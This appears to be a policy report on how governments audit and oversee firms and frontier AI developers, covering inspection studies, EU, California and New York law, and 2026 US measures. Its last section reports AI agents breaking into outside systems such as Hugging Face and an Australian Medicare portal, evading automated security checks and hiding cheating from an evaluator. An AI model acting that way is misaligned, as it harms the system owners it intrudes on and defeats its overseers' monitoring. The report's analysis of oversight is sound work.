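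The study's design was somewhat weaker than a clinical trial, though Levine told Congress that his team had analysed the inspections like one. A Department of Labor review rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" because the researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample and had to find comparable firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the list. Still, injuries and business results had followed similar trends in the inspected and comparison firms before the inspections, which makes other explanations less likely.

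The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose by lottery which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries at inspected workplaces by about 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate of 9% over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. The foundation's figure does not adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that the agency inspected within the next three years anyway, which probably explains part of the difference. Both reductions are modest, but an inspection cost the agency only about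 $3,400.

These studies may understate the total effect of having inspectors. Both inspected and uninspected firms might fix dangerous machines in case an inspector comes, and comparing the two groups would miss that improvement. According to Levine, a firm that is inspected may correct a violation, learn something from the inspector, or pay more attention to safety. If most of the benefit comes from advice, even a body without powers to punish could be useful. The study cannot show whether it does, because Cal/OSHA's inspectors gave advice and enforced the law on the same visits.

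### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City tried a much weaker form of checking with Local Law 144. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they are using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

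The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.8. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is usually a reason to investigate possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can comply by publishing that number, although the employer might still violate other discrimination laws.

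New York City requires employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to publish the results of bias audits and to notify candidates. Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 students look for these audits and notices as if applying for jobs at 391 employers. The students found audits from only 18 employers and notices from 13.

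An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, so the number of violators is unknown. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law requires an audit only if the employer relies on the hiring tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% may not need an audit, but one that reverses those weights does. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions.

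Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a company's lawyers might decide it is safer to ignore the law than to publish evidence of discrimination that someone could use in court. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Nearly all published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because most hiring tools are fair, or because employers with bad results kept them private.

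The audits were not standardised. *Auditing Work*, a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law did not clearly define "independent auditor", so auditors, software vendors and employers had to work out the meaning in practice.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, including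 interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

Critics who doubt that governments can write workable rules for AI can fairly cite Local Law 144. But the city hardly enforced the law, so it does not show that mandatory audits cannot work. No one knows whether the law reduced discrimination, because most employers published nothing that researchers could compare over time.

### What made the checks work

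| Check | Who chose and paid the checker | Did anyone recheck the findings? | What could follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Hardly ever | Fines or closure, but officials did not trust the audits |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers chose, a central fund paid | Yes, 20% of readings | The same penalties, with better evidence |
| California inspections | The state | Not reported | The firm had to correct violations |
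| New York City | The employer | City officials reviewed 32 audits but missed most of the potential problems | No duty to fix the software |

Companies hired their own auditors in both Gujarat's old system and New York, but changing that would not have been enough in New York. Gujarat's regulator already imposed serious penalties but lacked honest information, so the worst polluters had a reason to act once it had that information. In New York, an employer could meet Local Law 144's requirements by publishing an honest audit, even if the audit revealed severe bias.

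Someone other than the company also has to decide whether the company needs an audit. Otherwise the companies with the most to hide can avoid one, however honest the auditors are. The Gujarat reform did not solve this problem. In both groups, roughly three factories in ten filed no audit, usually claiming that the rules did not cover them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old system the dirtiest factories were among those that filed none.

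### How well does this evidence apply to frontier AI?

The findings about auditors' incentives probably apply best to AI, because they don't depend on anything specific to pollution. An evaluator that needs a developer's money or goodwill has a similar reason to soften a report. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Inspections reduced workplace injuries by 9.4%, but they could reduce the risk from a new AI model by a very different amount.

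Because there are only a few frontier AI developers, a regulator could examine all of them year-round and would hardly need to choose which to inspect. The US federal workplace safety agency, by contrast, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

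But independence is harder to protect when auditors have so few potential clients. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one factory owner could look for work at hundreds of other factories. If there were only five frontier developers, an auditor who upset one could lose a fifth of the market. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove much of this pressure, as long as the developers did not control it.

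Random assignment would need more adjustment because an AI auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, while a pollution auditor can learn in a day what a factory does. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where clients are this complex. However, a longer assignment gives the auditor and the company more time to become close. Duflo and colleagues add that auditors in a concentrated market may care more about their reputation, but they think American experience shows that this does not keep reports reliable without government oversight.

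A safety test is also much harder to recheck than a pollution reading. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, use the same method, and compare the result with a legal limit. AI researchers have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. Suppose one team concludes that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, and a second team gets it to help. The first team may have been dishonest, or the second may have been better at writing prompts. A bonus for matching the second team's answer could therefore penalize a team that did honest work.

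Backchecks would be more useful for establishing facts about a developer's conduct. An inspector could use documents and computer logs to check whether the developer ran the tests it described, tested the version it released, and reported an incident on time. The inspector could do this even when experts disagree about the model. But a developer could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model, just as an employer in New York could publish an accurate audit of a biased tool.

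It is also hard to measure the success of oversight by counting disasters when disasters are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and oversight cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe is about 90% without oversight and 95% with it, so a quiet decade would be almost as likely if the overseers had done nothing as if they had halved the risk. Aviation and nuclear power also involve rare and severe accidents, but their best-known failures of oversight, such as Boeing employees certifying their own company's aircraft and Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima, are individual cases with no comparison group.

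An AI regulator would have to judge its work by events more frequent than catastrophes, such as agents ignoring their instructions or gaining access to systems they should not reach. This resembles counting minor injuries in a factory to prevent deaths. It works only if small and large failures have the same causes, and nobody has enough data to know whether they do for frontier AI. Even if a developer became very good at preventing the events the regulator counted, a different kind of failure could still cause a catastrophe.

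## What can governments require of frontier AI developers today?

By December 2026 the European Union had the widest powers over frontier developers. It could demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines that could exceed €1bn. California required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York had passed a similar law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had no such law and relied on testing and safety commitments that companies accepted voluntarily.

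### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for developers cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

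Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer never properly tested whether its new model can break into computer systems. A lawyers' guide on Mondaq describes how the case could escalate:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer to produce its test records and any other information needed to show that it complied. The request has to give a purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines.
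2. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. If the evaluation finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to correct it. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. These powers are in Article 93.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

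The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. A developer with a turnover of €50bn could therefore be fined up to €1.5bn, while one with a turnover of €200m could be fined up to €15m, because 3% of its turnover is only €6m. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation, so a company cannot count on a smaller fine by staying silent about a violation.

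The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can help the office find problems by complaining to it about the developer.

These powers allow the Commission, a body outside the company, to stop a model, but they are limited. A developer does not need permission to release a model, so customers may already be using it when an investigation starts. If the Commission restricts a model in Europe, an American developer can still train it, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. The threat of restriction works because the European market is valuable to developers, so it is weaker against a company that earns little there.

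The Commission's powers over models are mostly to obtain documents and run tests. When a developer builds a product, such as a chatbot, on its own model, the AI Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's guide. Interviews can reveal how the company reached a decision, which test records may not show.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue in the previous year.

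Most of the duties fall on large developers. They must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, respond to incidents and use outside evaluators. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

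Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they choose another "reasonable schedule". This duty covers unreleased models. For example, a developer that uses an unreleased model to build its next one must tell the state about any catastrophic risk it has assessed from that use.

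Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. The law doesn't set a separate safety standard. The developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company's promises are therefore enforceable until it changes them, unlike those in the voluntary safety report discussed earlier. But if the framework promises little, the state has little to enforce.

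### Which incidents does a developer have to report?

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident, which is narrow. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require a report, because theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a developer loses control of a model and it destroys $200m of a hospital group's data without injuring anyone, the developer probably does not have to report that either. Loss of control also counts only if someone dies or is hurt, and the damage is well below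 the $1bn threshold.

California requires developers to report only one kind of incident even if it causes no injury or large loss. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Such reports are close to the early warning an AI regulator would want. Apart from them, California will mostly learn of disasters, which are too rare to show whether oversight is working.

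The reports are exempt from California's public records law. This makes outside scrutiny harder, but it probably makes developers more willing to report, because an embarrassing public report could cost them far more in lost customers than any penalty would. The public will get an anonymised yearly summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

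### Whistleblowers and penalties in California

Employees can give the state information that a company does not disclose. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Developers cannot use contracts to forbid such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

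An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report was more likely than not a factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. This helps an employee whose manager claims to have fired her for poor performance.

However, the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who designs data centres and sees evidence of a cover-up has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

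The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1m per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50bn a year. A penalty of that size could still be enough to make companies file reports, because reports cost little to write and the law keeps them confidential. But it would hardly change a decision that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, such as delaying a release to put in place safeguards that the company's own framework requires.

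SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but it sets no civil penalty if they fail to do so. Lawsuits do little to make up for this, since smaller companies are the least able to pay for a disaster. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that smaller developers might need their own rules later. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

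### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and uses the same $500m threshold for large developers. It applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in New York, but exempts academic research.

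New York will require large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports, much as California does. The main difference is that New York requires a developer to notify the state within 72 hours of identifying an incident, while California allows fifteen days. If an unrelated company has modified the model, the original developer may state what it does not know about the incident, according to a provision quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This provision will matter most for open-weight models.

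New York is also creating a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that the office will administer the law and enforce parts of it, while the Attorney General can enforce other parts. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight. In California, incident reports go to an emergency agency with many other duties. New York's office could build a staff that does little besides this work, though how well it judges the reports will depend on whom it hires.

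The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState reports that the final law lacks the whistleblower protection and outside audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
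|---|---|---|---|
| Applies or enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" for the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Who enforces it | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |

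Other states have gone further on particular points. Illinois, for example, will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

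A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. During that time officials can look for dangerous abilities and help decide who should get the model first, so that defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The order gives officials no power to delay the release if they find something alarming. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

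An earlier draft of the order would have given officials 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that agencies finished designing the scheme by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the scheme.

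The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The criteria are narrow because they concern only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The tests are also classified, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer that skipped the review had a model that needed it.

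The federal government has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. The same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. So a president can sometimes obtain more from a company than the order's wording suggests. But other developers can learn little from a case like this about what would lead to the same treatment, whereas they could learn it in advance from a published rule.

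### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and does not mean a machine far beyond people.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers:

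1. internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

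The Accord creates no new legal duty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

At first the Accord set no deadlines, which made it hard to say when a company had failed to keep it. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines with them, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

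Journalists and members of Congress can use these dates to check some simple facts, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, but the quality of the audit will be harder to judge. Each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, and no public standard defines what counts as passing. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send them to the government. The directors' duty is to the company, but a disaster could hurt people who have no connection with it.

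There is still a case for the Accord. It took one meeting to sign, whereas SB 53 took nine months to pass. The Accord also covers all six companies wherever they work in the United States. A board that has received an auditor's written warning may find it harder to claim in court that it knew nothing. Companies that get used to audits may object less when a legislature makes audits compulsory.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which carries a legal risk because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute requiring the same standards would remove much of this risk, because each company could follow the law without needing an agreement with its rivals.

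### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a broken promise?

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still break the law if it misled its customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has often used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices.

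If a company told business customers that an outside auditor monitors its models but never hired one, the FTC would have a good case, since the claim is plainly false and a hospital or bank might have relied on it. If the company promised only to "aim" for its board committee to first meet in January, and the committee met in March, it would be hard to say that the company deceived anyone. A careless audit would fall between these two cases, because the Accord does not define an audit and the FTC would have to show what customers reasonably understood the word to mean.

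If the FTC wins a case over a first offence under Section 5, it usually obtains only an order against repeating the deception, and it can seek civil penalties if the company then violates the order. The agency must also be willing to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the administration's AI policy, and the administration prefers self-policing. However, Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among several bodies that are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

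California can enforce the same promise more directly. If a large developer's published framework says an outside auditor will check its controls, the developer violates SB 53 if it fails to hire one, and the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that any customer was misled. The $1m limit still applies. A company that makes the promise only through the Accord avoids this risk.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

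Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Large AI companies have reason to want this because one national rule would be easier to follow than fifty different ones. The Trump administration wants it too. In December 2025, the president signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that pass or enforce them, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to start work on a federal reporting standard for AI (*AI Policy Newsletter*, 2025).

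An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration needs a court to rule that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or it needs Congress to pass a new federal law that overrides it. Rubin and colleagues expected legal hurdles, and a year later SB 53 was still in force. MultiState thinks New York's law may be more likely to survive a challenge because it covers only models with a connection to the state.

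Congress looks unlikely to help the administration override state AI laws. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects no broad pre-emption of those laws, because Democrats, who won both chambers in November, generally want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. Maria Cantwell, the senator in line to chair the committee that handles most AI bills, has opposed overriding state laws. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone.

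The two state laws allow for a federal reporting system. California can let developers follow federal incident rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, and New York's new office will be able to approve federal alternatives. A developer could then report each incident once, which would address part of the industry's complaint about conflicting rules without repealing either state law.

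### The new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats will have at least 260 of the 435 House seats after a recount in Minnesota on 3 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* (2026). Some published totals are lower because they predate the last results. Two Louisiana seats depend on run-offs on 12 December, which Republicans are favoured to win. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44.

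That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes there. If Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. If every member voted, that would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 28 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants strict AI rules, thinks a strong bill could probably win 60 Senate votes. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for action on AI. But Wiblin doubts that such a bill could survive a veto at today's level of concern. He sees signs of larger majorities for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring "kill switches" that can shut a system down.

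Several bills propose federal duties. The FRONTIER Act would require internal risk management, stronger corporate governance and independent evaluation. These requirements resemble a binding version of the Accord. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes other bipartisan proposals for incident reporting, testing before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems. None has become law. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will have an ally in Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has now won a seat in the House.

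Lawmakers will also have to divide their time between AI and other issues. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January, but the quick votes Democrats have promised are on health care, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

Congress can try to get around a veto by adding AI provisions to a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the yearly defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI, the government's testing centre, this way. The approach suits modest measures best, because both parties have to agree on the final text, and a president who strongly objected to a provision could still bargain to remove it.

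Committees can also investigate companies without the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which require a person to testify or hand over documents. An executive who defies a subpoena or lies under oath risks prosecution. Wiblin wants the chairs to ask developers which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the public any of this while a model is still in training.

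## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about oversight?

From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into outside computer systems without being told to. They reached the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government website, among others. Anthropic and Google later reported similar incidents. Governments learned of all of these incidents from the companies, the victims or the press, and by early December none had announced a fine or restricted a model because of them.

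### OpenAI and Hugging Face

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's engineers notice some unauthorised network traffic but do not understand its significance |
| 12 May | RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, closes to new users for four days |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been breached |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and says so publicly soon afterwards |
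| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two research groups publish an independent assessment |
| September | OpenAI confirms that its agents had also used RubyGems and a German wiki in the spring |

The first signs came two months before the attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider meaning only after an audit in July. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the organisation behind RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI says its agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Both OpenAI and RubyGems had evidence in May, but no outside body was collecting it from both.

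OpenAI later accepted that it had missed a chance to prevent the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, so a person looking in the right place might have caught them.

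OpenAI was slower to discuss the earlier incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). As members of the minority party, they could not compel it to answer. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. It confirmed the RubyGems incident days later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the company's involvement.

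### The Medicare statistics portal

In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. All times are Australian.

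| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal, and nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
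| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the incident |

OpenAI told the government about the break-in 83 days after it happened. The company had learned of it no more than 54 days after it happened, then took at least 29 days to email the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to an address meant for public tips about security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the choice of address unacceptable.

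A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If Australia had used California's limit of 15 days from discovery, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks sooner. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought that forward to 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, though a duty to monitor agents while they run could have. The last nine days were the government's own delay, and no duty on OpenAI would have removed them, except perhaps a duty to contact someone who was certain to read the message.

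The public knows these details because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. The documents record the agency's actions almost to the minute, but they don't show exactly when OpenAI found out, only that it knew by 12 August.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic announced three cases of its own on 30 July and a fourth later. It detected them itself, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Brussels Times also mentions Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Several developers had the same problem, so unusual carelessness at one of them was probably not the cause.

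### Did the companies have to report?

European Union law imposed the clearest reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Fortune gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but Article 55 doesn't include those numbers. A separate code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly.

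It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that is not on the market. OpenAI says the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, describes the AI Act as product legislation built around when a product goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the law, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

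The European Commission disagrees. Its spokesman says it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage serious risks starts with a model's first large training run. This reading fits the law's purpose, since a provider already has to assess a model long before selling it, but no court has ruled on it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

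OpenAI reported some incidents but not others. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. It had no official report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

American law is no clearer. According to Fortune, no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose the incidents. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack on Hugging Face would count as a critical safety incident under the California, New York and Illinois laws, and New York's law was not yet in force.

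The attack would probably meet California's definition only through the provision on models that deceive their developers, because nobody has reported a death, an injury or $1bn of damage. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by the UN scientific panel, report that OpenAI's agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But the provision excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and lawyers might disagree about whether a test of the agents' hacking skills was one.

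Even a company that wants to obey the law could reasonably be unsure what to report. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing what happens when its systems behave unexpectedly, and promised to publish a framework.

### How Europe used its new powers

The AI Office sent its first binding requests in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Both sets concerned general practice, and the office would probably have sent them even without the attacks.

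OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited, but not verified, in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November the office sent both companies further, more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed.

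Three months after it gained its powers, the Commission still could not count the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had sent reports, but that the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. This limits what requests for information can achieve, because the Commission can fine a company for withholding test records but cannot obtain information the company does not have.

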